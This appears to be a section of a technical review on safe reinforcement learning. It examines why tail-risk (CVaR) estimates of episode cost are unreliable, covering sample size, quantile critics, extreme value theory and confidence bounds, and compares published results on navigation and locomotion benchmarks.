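Assuming the wrong distribution shape, as with the Gaussian in EcoAnt, is only one way to misjudge a tail. In a simple example that helps separate this error from others, an episode costs 1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so the average cost is 10. The true CVaR is 100 at α = 0.1, where the costly episodes make up a tenth of the tail, and 1,000 at α = 0.01, where they make up the whole tail.

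### Too few episodes

A test of 100 episodes contains no costly episode 37% of the time, and the estimated CVaR is then 0 at every α. Another 37% of the time it contains exactly one, and the estimates are correct, at 100 for α = 0.1 and 1,000 for α = 0.01. Otherwise it contains two or more, and the estimate at α = 0.1 is at least double the true value. At α = 0.1, these overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. At α = 0.01, the estimate is the highest of the 100 costs, so it can never exceed the true value of 1,000, and it averages only 634.

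It takes about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the cost at least once, and about 10,000 to reduce the standard error of the tail estimate at α = 0.1 to a tenth of the true value. Tetteh and Fleming run 100 test episodes for each trained policy, so each of their tail figures is an average of ten episodes, which they list as a limitation. Ten episodes are enough to detect a policy whose tail cost is many times the limit, but an estimate of 0 is much weaker evidence that a policy meets the limit. That evidence is weaker still if the policy was selected for its test result, because a developer who tests ten policies like the one in the example, with 100 episodes each, has a 99% chance of finding at least one that shows no cost in its test.

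### Too few quantiles

Even unlimited data would not help a critic that cannot represent the rare cost. As *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) explains, a computer cannot store a full return distribution exactly. A critic with N evenly spaced quantiles misses a cost whose probability is below 1/(2N), or 3.1% for 16 quantiles and 1.6% for 32. The highest quantiles these critics estimate are the 0.969- and 0.984-quantiles, which are both 0 in the example.

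| Estimate | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 100 | 1,000 |
| 16 or 32 exact quantiles | 0 | 0 |
| 51 exact quantiles | 167 | 1,000 |
| 100 exact quantiles | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gaussian with exact mean and variance | 185 | 275 |

The estimate needs at least 51 levels to include the cost. With 51, one quantile moves to 1,000, but it represents almost 2% of the probability instead of 1%, so the estimate at α = 0.1 is too high.

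The rare cost does affect the Gaussian critic's estimate, because it accounts for most of the standard deviation of 99.5. But the Gaussian spreads the risk over a smooth curve, so the estimate is too high at α = 0.1 and far too low at α = 0.01.

An implicit quantile network has no highest quantile level, but its estimates are noisy. Keswani and colleagues average 32 random levels from the upper half of the distribution. On average, only one in 50 of these levels falls above 0.99, so even a perfect network would estimate the CVaR at α = 0.5 as 0 about 52% of the time, when the true value is 20. This noise averages out over many updates, unlike the error from fixed levels.

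### What training adds

A critic's targets come from its own predictions, so rounding at each step can lose a rare cost. Suppose the critic has 51 quantiles and 40% of episodes pass through a dangerous state, where a cost of 1,000 has a probability of 0.025. The cost's overall probability is 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01, just above the 0.0098 that 51 quantiles can register, so a direct fit can detect it. But the critic represents the dangerous state with one of its 51 quantiles at 1,000, which rounds the probability there down to 0.0196. The targets at the start of the episode then give the cost a probability of only 0.4 × 0.0196 = 0.0078, so the critic predicts 0 at every quantile. With other numbers, the same rounding can make a rare cost look more likely than it is.

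Learned quantiles can also be in the wrong order, with the predicted 0.95-quantile below the 0.9-quantile. Luo and colleagues sort the predictions to fix this. In *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) treat such crossings as evidence of a substantial gap between estimated and true quantiles, and note that precision in the tail depends heavily on how often the data contain tail events.

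Huber smoothing with κ = 1 moves the highest of 32 quantiles only from 0 to 0.64. But if the designer rescales costs so that 1,000 becomes 1, the highest two of 16 quantiles become 238 and 89 in the original units. Their average of 164 is closer to the true 100 than the exact fit's 0, but only by accident.

The replay buffer is another source of error. Old transitions remain valid because the outcome of a given action in a given state does not depend on the policy, but they determine where the critic is accurate. If the current policy often selects actions that are rare in the buffer, the critic has to extrapolate their cost.

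Oversampling costly transitions raises the estimate, and Tetteh and Fleming mention no correction for this. At their sampling rate, a cost with a 1% probability appears to have a 4.2% probability if the costly outcome is in the oversampled group and the harmless one is not. This moves one of 16 quantiles to 1,000 and raises the CVaR estimate at α = 0.1 from 0 to 500. Weighting the samples to undo the oversampling would restore the correct probability, but the estimate would return to 0 because 16 quantiles are too few to represent a 1% event.

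As a policy learns to avoid extreme costs, it collects less data about them. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that extreme costs became increasingly rare as training progressed, which left their tail estimates sensitive to individual values. A replay buffer of a million transitions, the size Keswani and colleagues use, holds 1,000 full-length episodes, or about ten costly ones in the example. If the policy improves until the probability of a costly episode is 0.001, a full buffer has a 37% chance of containing none, although the CVaR at α = 0.01 is still 100. Nothing in such a buffer trains the critic to keep predicting the cost, so the policy may drift back towards it.

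### A bound on the CVaR error

Keswani and colleagues prove a limit on how far a critic's CVaR can be from the true value. Let e(u) be the error of the predicted quantile at level u, and let

$$e_{\mathrm{rms}}=\sqrt{\int_0^1 e(u)^2\,du}$$

be the root mean squared error over all levels. The error in CVaR is the average of e(u) over the top fraction α, and an average cannot be larger in size than the root mean square over the same range. Squared errors outside the tail can only add to the total, so

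$$|\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}e(u)^2\,du}\;\le\;\frac{e_{\mathrm{rms}}}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

A critic that predicts 0 at every level has an error of 1,000 on the top 1% of levels and 0 elsewhere, so its root mean square error is 100. At α = 0.1, the bound is 316 and the actual error is 100. At α = 0.01, both are 1,000, so no better bound of this form is possible.

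In principle, a designer could subtract this margin from the cost limit and train against the stricter limit. Keswani and colleagues do not, partly because calculating the error requires the unknown true distribution. They argue that the error stays small because the critic's quantile Huber loss falls quickly to a low value.

A critic can have a low loss and still miss rare costs, as the example shows. Averaged over all levels, the quantile loss (without smoothing) is 4.95 for perfect predictions and 5.00 for a critic that always predicts 0, so missing the event completely raises the loss by only 1%. If the data contain no costly episode, the critic that always predicts 0 has zero loss. In training, the loss also compares the critic with targets from its own predictions, so a low loss means only that the predictions agree with each other.

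Keswani and colleagues also derive a looser guarantee for a limit on the average, (d + e_rms)/α, and conclude that limiting the estimated CVaR controls the tail better. But the error in the estimated average can be much smaller than e_rms. For the all-zero critic, it is 10, while e_rms is 100. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, limiting the estimated average then guarantees (25 + 10)/0.1 = 350, and limiting the estimated CVaR guarantees 25 + 316 = 341. At α = 0.01, the difference is large, with guarantees of 3,500 for the average and 1,025 for CVaR.

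### Checking predictions against simulated outcomes

We can test a critic's tail estimate directly by restarting a simulator many times from the same state and comparing the outcomes with the critic's prediction. Such tests seem rare for the CVaR of cost critics. Wu and colleagues compared only the averages of predicted and actual costs. Tetteh and Fleming train quantile and Gaussian cost critics and measure the actual cost tails of the resulting policies, but don't compare those tails with the critics' predictions. The closest evidence comes from critics that predict returns rather than costs.

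Dabney and colleagues' grid-world check with 1,000 rollouts was encouraging, but it measured the error over all quantiles rather than in the tail alone. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) compared several agents' learned distributions with simulated ones in another grid world. The agents learned the best policy, but some of their distributions did not match the true ones. The paper advises against using one common training method for learning risk-aware policies.

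*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested whether the errors matter for decisions in a larger study, which trained 33 agents on three simplified Atari games using fixed quantiles, implicit quantiles and C51. For each agent, the study selected 49 states and ran 2,000 rollouts for each of the two actions with the highest predicted average returns. It looked for predicted risk trade-offs, where neither action is better at every quantile, so a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one might choose differently.

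Among the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the rollouts refuted between 40% and 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and the type of critic. Across all 1,617 audited states, they confirmed none. Some refutations are a selection effect, because picking the largest predictions also picks the largest errors. But the quantile agents' critics were no better than chance at locating the risk, since the rollouts refuted 79% of their predictions, compared with 81% when the predictions were randomly shuffled among states.

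Prasad also tested CVaR directly, in states where the rollouts showed a clear difference between the two actions at α = 0.1. The table shows how often choosing the action by the fixed-quantile critic's CVaR gave the truly safer one, and how often choosing the action with the higher predicted average did.

| Game | States | Chosen by CVaR | Chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
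| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |

These are small samples from the states with the largest predicted trade-offs. In Seaquest, though, following the critic's CVaR was worse than choosing at random, and Prasad found no signal that a user could check in advance to determine which kind of game they had.

The method itself can detect real risk. In a control task, the agent walked along a ten-step corridor and chose at each step between a sure reward and a coin toss with the same average, with the stakes visible in advance. The audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs, and the critic's CVaR identified the safer action at least 99% of the time. But a coin toss has a bad outcome half the time, so the control provides little evidence about whether a critic can learn a 1% event.

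The errors that Prasad found were mostly predictions of risk where none existed. In 14 of the 70 Breakout states with the largest predictions, the agent had already lost the ball and all 2,000 rollouts were identical, yet the critic predicted a risk trade-off. In a cost critic, errors like these would cause needless caution. The study was less suited to finding events that the critic missed. A 1% event would appear about 20 times in 2,000 rollouts, but an event with a probability of one in 10,000 would not appear at all 82% of the time.

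Three fixes did not solve the problem. Training the agent to maximise CVaR at α = 0.25 still left refutation rates of 88% to 98%. Averaging five critics lowered the rate from 95% to 57% in Asterix but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Rescaling the predictions made them pass the test only by shrinking them until they no longer indicated any real trade-off. Networks of the same design could fit the true distributions when Prasad trained them directly on rollouts, so the problem seems to be caused by learning from bootstrapped targets while the policy changes.

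Anyone who repeats such a test for costs can make the mistake Prasad made in the first audit. Copying a simulator also copies its random number generator, so every rollout repeats the same trajectory. Prasad initially concluded that all the predicted risk was false, because the rollouts used as ground truth had no randomness.

### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Statisticians who estimate floods or market crashes face the same shortage of data. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate: for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold b approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale ψ and a shape ξ, and larger ξ means a heavier tail. If a share p of episodes exceeds b and α is smaller than p, then for 0 < ξ < 1

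$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=b+\frac{\psi}{\xi}\Big[\Big(\frac{p}{\alpha}\Big)^{\xi}-1\Big],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+\frac{\psi+\xi(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-b)}{1-\xi}.$$

Every episode with a cost above b is used to estimate two parameters, which then describe the tail beyond the highest cost observed. Keswani and colleagues use the same model to bound violations. If costs beyond the VaR follow this distribution, a policy that meets its CVaR limit has a cost above d in at most a fraction α/e of episodes, or 3.7% at α = 0.1.

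The best evidence for the approach comes from finance. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) trained policies on the extrapolated CVaR. These could outperform policies trained on the ordinary sample estimate, which sometimes did badly when tail observations were scarce. The method needed policies with few parameters, but *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extended it to neural networks. In a hedging problem with rare extreme market moves, the two kinds of training led to similar behaviour in normal conditions, but the policies trained with extreme value theory had lower losses in extreme scenarios at every training sample size tested.

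Other researchers put the Pareto tail inside the critic. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) gives the tail its own scale and shape for every state and action. *EX-DRL* (2024) draws extra tail samples from the fitted distribution when it builds the critic's targets, without adding quantiles. The extra samples can steady the highest quantiles, but the top level of a critic with 16 evenly spaced quantiles is still 0.969.

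Gao and colleagues' algorithm for safety constraints, EVO, combines a Pareto fit with a trust region. It limits an extreme quantile of the discounted cost rather than CVaR. On training data from several tasks, the Pareto distribution fitted the tail better than a Gaussian did, but the fit was poor where extreme costs were only slightly higher than ordinary ones. In a navigation task, EVO consistently met its limit once the fit used more than 20 samples.

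Two parts of the method are open to doubt. To enlarge the sample, EVO takes costs from earlier policies and multiplies each by the ratio of the new to the old action probabilities. This corrects the average but distorts the tail. With a ratio of 0.5, a cost of 1,000 should become half as likely, but EVO turns it into a cost of 500. Gao and colleagues also prove that EVO's quantile estimate has a lower variance than direct quantile regression, but the proof gives both methods the same number of samples. In practice, EVO can use only the episodes above its threshold. If half of all episodes are above it, EVO's variance at the 0.99-quantile is about 1% lower than the direct method's, compared with about 50% lower when the sample sizes are equal.

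Extrapolation also assumes that moderate and extreme costs have the same origin. Suppose the example also includes minor violations, so that 10% of episodes cost more than 20, and the excess over 20 is exponentially distributed with a mean of 5. The formula, fitted to these episodes alone, gives a CVaR of about 37 at α = 0.01. If the cost of 1,000 comes from a separate cause, such as a fall, the true CVaR is still 1,000, and no amount of data on minor violations would reveal it.

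### Producing rare episodes on purpose

Importance sampling is easiest in a simulator, where the designer can make dangerous conditions more common. If half of the simulated episodes are costly instead of 1%, each costly episode gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 in the estimate. An estimate of the event's probability from 100 of these simulated episodes, costly or not, is then about as precise as one from 10,000 ordinary episodes.

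Luo and colleagues describe a method of this kind proposed by Greenberg and colleagues (2022). It uses the cross-entropy method to find high-risk environment settings, repeatedly shifting the sampling towards those that produced the worst outcomes. Luo and colleagues object that this requires control over the environment's dynamics, which is unrealistic in many problems. The designer must also have included the hazard among the adjustable settings, because reweighting cannot produce an accident that the simulator does not model.

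The second part of the proposal deals with a flat tail. At α = 0.005 in the example, every tail episode costs 1,000 and the VaR is also 1,000, so no episode has the overshoot above VaR that the policy gradient depends on. Cutting the probability of the event from 1% to 0.6% would make the policy safer but leave CVaR unchanged. A risk curriculum starts with α close to 1, where the same cut would reduce CVaR, and gradually lowers α to its target. This gives the learner a better signal from the costly episodes already in the data, but it doesn't add more of them.

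### Learning from episodes outside the tail

Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the episodes that an ordinary CVaR policy gradient discards, but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. For costs, this means replacing C with the larger of C and ν. The average capped cost is ν plus the expected excess of C over ν, so for a fixed ν, the policy that minimizes it also minimizes the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The policy can learn from an episode that stays below ν because it counts as a success. If no episode in a batch exceeds ν, all the capped costs are equal and the batch contains no information about the tail.

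Luo and colleagues use the discarded episodes to train a second policy. Their reasoning is that an agent often needs to be cautious in only a few states, as a driver might on an otherwise empty motorway. Their policy is a mixture,

$$\pi(a\mid x)=w(x)\,\pi_1(a\mid x)+(1-w(x))\,\pi_0(a\mid x),$$

where π₀ learns to maximise the average return from all stored episodes, and the CVaR gradient trains π₁ and the weight w. The risk-neutral part also helps the agent to reach good outcomes early in training, so the worst returns are no longer all the same.

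In a maze with α = 0.1, the short route crossed a cell with a highly variable reward. The ordinary CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy because most early episodes ended with the same low return. The mixture was given a ready-made risk-neutral policy in this task, and it learned to take the longer, safe route. With α = 0.2, two simulated robots trained with the mixture also learned to walk away from a region with noisy rewards, while those trained with the ordinary gradient stayed close to where they started.

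All these tasks maximise CVaR without a separate limit, and their hazards are common because the reward is noisy every time the agent enters the region. The robots' batches had 15 episodes, and a batch of that size would miss the running example's 1% event 86% of the time. The risk-neutral part could increase the danger by favouring any high-reward action whose rare cost is absent from the data.

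### Placing more quantiles in the tail

An implicit quantile network normally trains on quantile levels drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so only one in 100 falls above 0.99. Drawing half of the levels from the top tenth of that range raises the share to 5.5%. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) similarly trains a trading agent with a controller that adjusts the sampling to keep enough levels in the tail when α is small. In simulated markets, the full system reduced the worst losses without hurting typical performance, though it also included a safety layer that modified the agent's trades.

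A critic with fixed quantile levels could space them unevenly. In the example, spreading sixteen levels over the top tenth of the distribution would raise the estimate from 0 to 125. But the critic still needs the lower levels, because the median outcome from a dangerous state may lie in the tail of an earlier state's cost distribution.

Li and colleagues drop the lowest cost quantiles, which raises the estimate and so counters underestimation. But if the training data contain no costly episode, every quantile is 0, and dropping or adding quantiles doesn't change the estimate.

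### Confidence bounds from fresh episodes

Fresh test episodes can at least show how bad the unseen part of the tail might be. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the distance between the observed and true cumulative distributions, to encourage exploration. When the agent has rarely tried an action, the algorithm moves some probability from the action's worst outcomes to the best possible one, so that the agent tries the action and collects the missing data. The paper recommends the method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

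A safety test needs the opposite shift, towards the highest possible cost. With n episodes and 95% confidence, the probability to move is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For 100 episodes this is 0.122, so the worst tenth of episodes could all have the highest possible cost. If that cost is 1,000, as it is with 1,000 steps that cost at most 1 each, the upper bound on CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1,000, even if all 100 test episodes had zero cost. Lowering the bound to 25 would take about 240,000 episodes, all with zero cost.

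The inequality requires so many episodes because it covers every cost level at once. A simpler bound uses only the share of episodes with any cost. If 1,200 fresh episodes all have zero cost, then with 95% confidence that share is at most 0.25%, and CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 0.0025 × 1,000/0.1 = 25. At α = 0.01, the same bound of 25 requires about 12,000 zero-cost episodes.

These bounds account for events that never occurred in the test, provided that the maximum cost is known and the developer did not use the same episodes to choose the policy. But they apply only to the test conditions. A hazard missing from the simulator has zero probability there, however many episodes the developer runs.

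## Do trained policies keep their worst episodes within the limit?

Tetteh and Fleming called a trained policy tail-safe if the ten highest episode costs in its 100 tests averaged at most 25, the same limit they applied to the average cost.

They first tested five standard methods that limit only the average, on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The methods were SAC-Lagrangian, CPO, Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), and FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimization in policy space), a simpler relative of CPO. PointGoal2 is a harder version of PointGoal1.

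| Task | Method | Training runs | Return | Average cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |
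| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |

The tail cost, meaning the average over the worst tenth of episodes, was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine rows, the average cost over all episodes was also above the limit, so the averages alone are enough to show that those policies were unsafe. The exception is CPO on PointGoal1, which had an average cost of 19, within the limit, but a tail cost of 139. The worst tenth of episodes accounted for about 73% of its total cost. Its reward was also very low, so it did little of the task and still wasn't safe.

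### Four stricter constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within the limit without losing the return. They made 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, with four families of constraint:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs): a critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, the policy maximises return where the critic predicts none and only reduces the danger elsewhere.
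- Budget as state (4 runs): the policy sees its remaining cost budget, as in Sauté RL.
- Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs): λ follows the costs of the last ten training episodes instead of the average cost. With only ten episodes, the measured CVaR at α = 0.1 is simply the highest of the ten costs.
- Quantile-CVaR critic (9 runs): the actor's penalty averages the highest of 32 predicted quantiles, while λ follows the measured CVaR.

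All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only the last two families were tried, the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420. Among the methods with a multiplier λ, only runs with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their average costs were far over the limit.

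One explanation in the paper is that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so penalising the robot for entering them also discourages the task. This could explain the lost return but not the remaining cost. The hazards in PointGoal1 do not move, so a robot that starts outside them and stands still has a return of about zero and a cost of zero. The stricter methods ended with a similar return but a tail cost above 130. Training therefore failed to find a policy as safe as standing still, which suggests poor optimisation.

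### Safe tails in locomotion

The results were much better in four locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot earns reward for running but must stay within a speed limit. The main method here was OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC), which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from ORAC. It combines optimistic exploration with a penalty of λ times the average of the four highest of 16 predicted quantiles.

OQ-SAC keeps λ constant, at 20 to 30 in locomotion and 0.06 to 0.15 in navigation, where rewards are much smaller. The limit of 25 therefore affects training only through the designer's choice of λ for each task. In a single Ant run with an adjustable λ, the return reached 2,715 during training, but the final policy's return was −628.

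The next table gives the CVaR after training, with the return in brackets. The WCSAC column is for a version with a Gaussian critic, α = 0.1 and a constant λ.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 (2,868) | 597 (3,255) | 581 (3,146) | 0 (2,756) |
| Ant | 0.9 (2,656) | 6.1 (2,909) | 15 (171) | 4.5 (−683) |
| Hopper | 1.0 (877) | 97 (1,164) | 18 (517) | 180 (1,016) |
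| Walker2d | 10.7 (1,617) | 6.8 (1,273) | 54 (551) | 34 (481) |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in all three runs on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. On Walker2d it was tail-safe in four of five runs. The fifth had a CVaR of 28.3, which is too close to 25 for an average of ten episodes to show whether that run was tail-safe. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d, but PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe run on every task.

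These results do not show that the quantile critic made the policies safe. One variant of OQ-SAC averaged all 16 quantiles, so it penalised only the predicted average cost. It was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where it was tested, and on Hopper it had a higher return than the full method (1,246 compared with 877). A variant that kept the tail penalty but dropped the optimistic exploration was also safe on both tasks. No variant dropped both the tail penalty and the optimistic exploration, and all of them kept the hand-chosen λ, which may have mattered more than either.

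Ordinary methods could also work with a lower limit on the average. In single runs, both SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian became tail-safe on Hopper with a training limit of 5. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian did so with a limit of 10, but PPO-Lagrangian did not at any limit tried. At α = 0.1, only an average of at most 2.5 guarantees a CVaR within 25, so the success of these higher limits depended on how cost was spread across episodes.

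WCSAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, although its return on Ant was negative. Its failures on Hopper and Walker2d are weak evidence against the Gaussian critic, because WCSAC used λ = 5 on every task, while OQ-SAC used a larger value chosen for each task.

Locomotion was also an easier test of tail control. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian's average costs were 308 and 70, and its CVaRs were only 1.9 and 1.4 times those averages. Reducing cost in all episodes was therefore enough to control the tail. In the navigation tasks of the same comparison, SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR was 5.4 to 9.5 times its average cost.

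Locomotion also has little randomness. Lee and colleagues added noise to every action in their experiments because identical actions would otherwise have had identical outcomes. Tetteh and Fleming always used the policy's mean action in testing, so their locomotion episodes differed mainly in how the robot started.

### Why did navigation fail?

No method was tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks in the main comparison. CVaRs ranged from 76 to 475, and no average return was above 8. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail can be controlled where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In 200 further test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all episodes on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only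 7% of episodes were safe.

This explanation nearly restates the result, because if every episode has a cost of at most 25, the worst tenth must also average at most 25. A designer would need a sign that is visible beforehand to predict which tails can be controlled. The paper suggests that one such sign may be whether costs under an ordinary policy fall into separate low and high groups. The evidence is one SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah, where costs formed such groups, and one on PointButton1, where they were more spread out.

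A test that varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 is closer to an experiment. It used OQ-SAC with λ = 0.06 and one training run per setting.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail grew with the number of hazards, except in the setting with two. No setting was tail-safe, even the one with a single hazard, where 90% of episodes were within the limit and had an average return of 28.0. The test held λ constant, so it shows how much worse the tail gets under the same penalty, but not whether a larger λ would have controlled it.

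The result for two hazards probably comes from a failed training run. The task should be easier than with four hazards, where the robot earned a return of 27 under the same settings. Instead, the robot earned nothing, and its six unsafe episodes had an average cost of at least 177. If optimisation can fail this badly by chance, that may also explain some of the other navigation failures, and three training runs per method are too few to rule this out.

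Too little training is another possible cause, since these runs had a million steps each. In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained for ten million steps, with six runs per method and the same limit of 25. Their method, also called SteinGate, compares recent episode costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable. When the costs are close enough to the reference, the update improves reward, and otherwise it only reduces cost. CPO makes both kinds of update, so plain CPO is a natural baseline.

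The table covers the last fifth of training, and the returns include only episodes within the limit. In the circle tasks, the robot earns reward for circling but must stay inside a boundary.

| Task | CPO: episodes within the limit | CPO: return | SteinGate: episodes within the limit | SteinGate: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8% | 19.2 | 98.7% | 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7% | 22.9 | 99.8% | 12.7 |
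| PointCircle1 | 77.5% | 47.2 | 99.2% | 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8% | 18.2 | 99.7% | 16.8 |

A policy can therefore produce safe episodes with a substantial return on PointGoal1 nearly all the time, which is evidence that a feasible policy exists. However, longer training alone was not enough, because CPO still exceeded the limit in about three-quarters of its episodes after ten million steps. On the two goal tasks, the safe policies also earned about half of CPO's return. On the circle tasks, safety reduced the return very little, so the difficulty seems to depend on where the hazards are and not on navigation itself.

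These percentages measure how often episodes exceed the limit, not by how much. SteinGate caps every cost at the limit before comparing them, so it treats costs of 26 and 500 alike. If the 1.3% of PointGoal1 episodes over the limit cost 200 each and the rest cost nothing, the CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 26, just over the limit. If they cost 50 each, it would be 6.5. The episodes also come from many successive policies during training, so they do not show the tail of any single final policy's cost distribution.

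*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* measures CVaR after training, on a version of PointGoal1 modified to have 400 longer steps per episode and a cost limit of 10. After ten training runs of five million steps, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 35.1, and its worst quarter of episodes had an average cost of 31.0. ORAC, trained with α = 0.25, reduced that average to 10.0 and kept 93% of SAC-Lagrangian's return. This is good evidence that a navigation policy can have much less costly worst episodes and still perform its task. However, because the 10.0 is an average over the worst quarter, the worst tenth could still have averaged up to 25, or two and a half times the limit.

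These results make poor optimisation and too little training more likely explanations for PointGoal1 than the lack of a feasible policy. It is still unclear whether a tail-safe policy can earn a return of 25 in the original task. The answer is even less certain for PointGoal2 and PointButton1 with full-length episodes.

### The same kind of task with a different cost

Tetteh and Fleming found tail-safe policies only in locomotion tasks with a speed limit, and all the failures were in navigation among hazards. Their data therefore cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of its cost.

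In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) replaced the usual costs in three navigation and two locomotion tasks with a small penalty for large actions plus a penalty of 5 or 10 whenever the size of the robot's observation vector exceeded 15. They trained each of seven methods five times on each task, for a total of 175 runs of a million steps each. They limited the average cost per step, setting the limit at 0.65 in the navigation tasks.

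With this cost, tail costs on the navigation tasks were often within the limit. On Goal1, BCPPO had a return of 17.4 and a CVaR of 0.17, compared with 18.8 and 2.01 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Button1, BCPPO had a return of 15.3 and a CVaR of 0.25, compared with 14.8 and 1.35 for PPO-Lagrangian. Tail costs on navigation tasks can therefore sometimes be controlled, even after only a million steps. But the new cost does not depend directly on hazards, so these policies may have driven through them.

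BCPPO trains five critics to predict the average cost and does not estimate the tail. It penalises actions for which the critics' predictions differ, since this often means that data are scarce. If an action has a 1% chance of a cost of 1,000 and there is enough data to learn this, all five critics can predict an average of 10, and the action gets almost no penalty. The penalty also disappears whenever λ is zero. On the Ant task, the limit was so loose that λ was positive in only 0.1% of the recorded updates.

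No other method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. The disagreement penalty may not explain this result, because removing it had mixed effects on return and CVaR across the three tasks tested. PPO with a quantile cost critic and PPO with extra weight on high-cost episodes also kept their CVaRs, averaged over training runs, within the limit on all five tasks.

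Of the 175 final policies, 18 kept their average cost within the limit but had a CVaR above it. Hou and colleagues used α = 0.05 and only 20 test episodes per policy, so each CVaR is the cost of the worst episode. This estimate tends to be too low, so the true number of such policies may be higher. For about 90% of policies, the average and the CVaR were either both within the limit or both above it.

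### What an average cost leaves unknown

When the average cost is 20, the CVaR at α = 0.1 can be as high as 200, and a trained policy can reach that maximum. On the navigation task PointPush1, OQ-SAC had an average cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204, which exceeds 200 only because of rounding. Nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes, as with the invented policy A. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of only 8 on the same task and a CVaR of 76.

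An average also does not show whether the robot does its task in the safe episodes. CPO's 19 on PointGoal1 came with a return of 2.9, but averaging return separately would not reveal whether a policy stood still in most episodes and earned all its reward in the dangerous ones. To detect this, an evaluation has to record each episode's return and cost together, as Tetteh and Fleming did for several policies.

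Papers on tail risk, including the one by Keswani and colleagues, often still report averages. Gao and colleagues write that EVO maintains zero constraint violations, but their evidence is a curve of average cost that stays below 25. Chemingui and colleagues counted individual episodes on PointGoal1 and found that 1.2% of EVO's episodes late in training exceeded the limit.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) also aim to limit the CVaR of episode cost but report the average cost. Their method, VIA, raises λ when the estimated VaR plus the average cost exceeds the limit, but that sum can be much lower than the CVaR. For policy A, any value between 0 and 100 is a valid VaR for the worst tenth of episodes. The sum could therefore be little more than 10 while the CVaR is 100, and only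 measuring the costs of the worst episodes would reveal the mistake.

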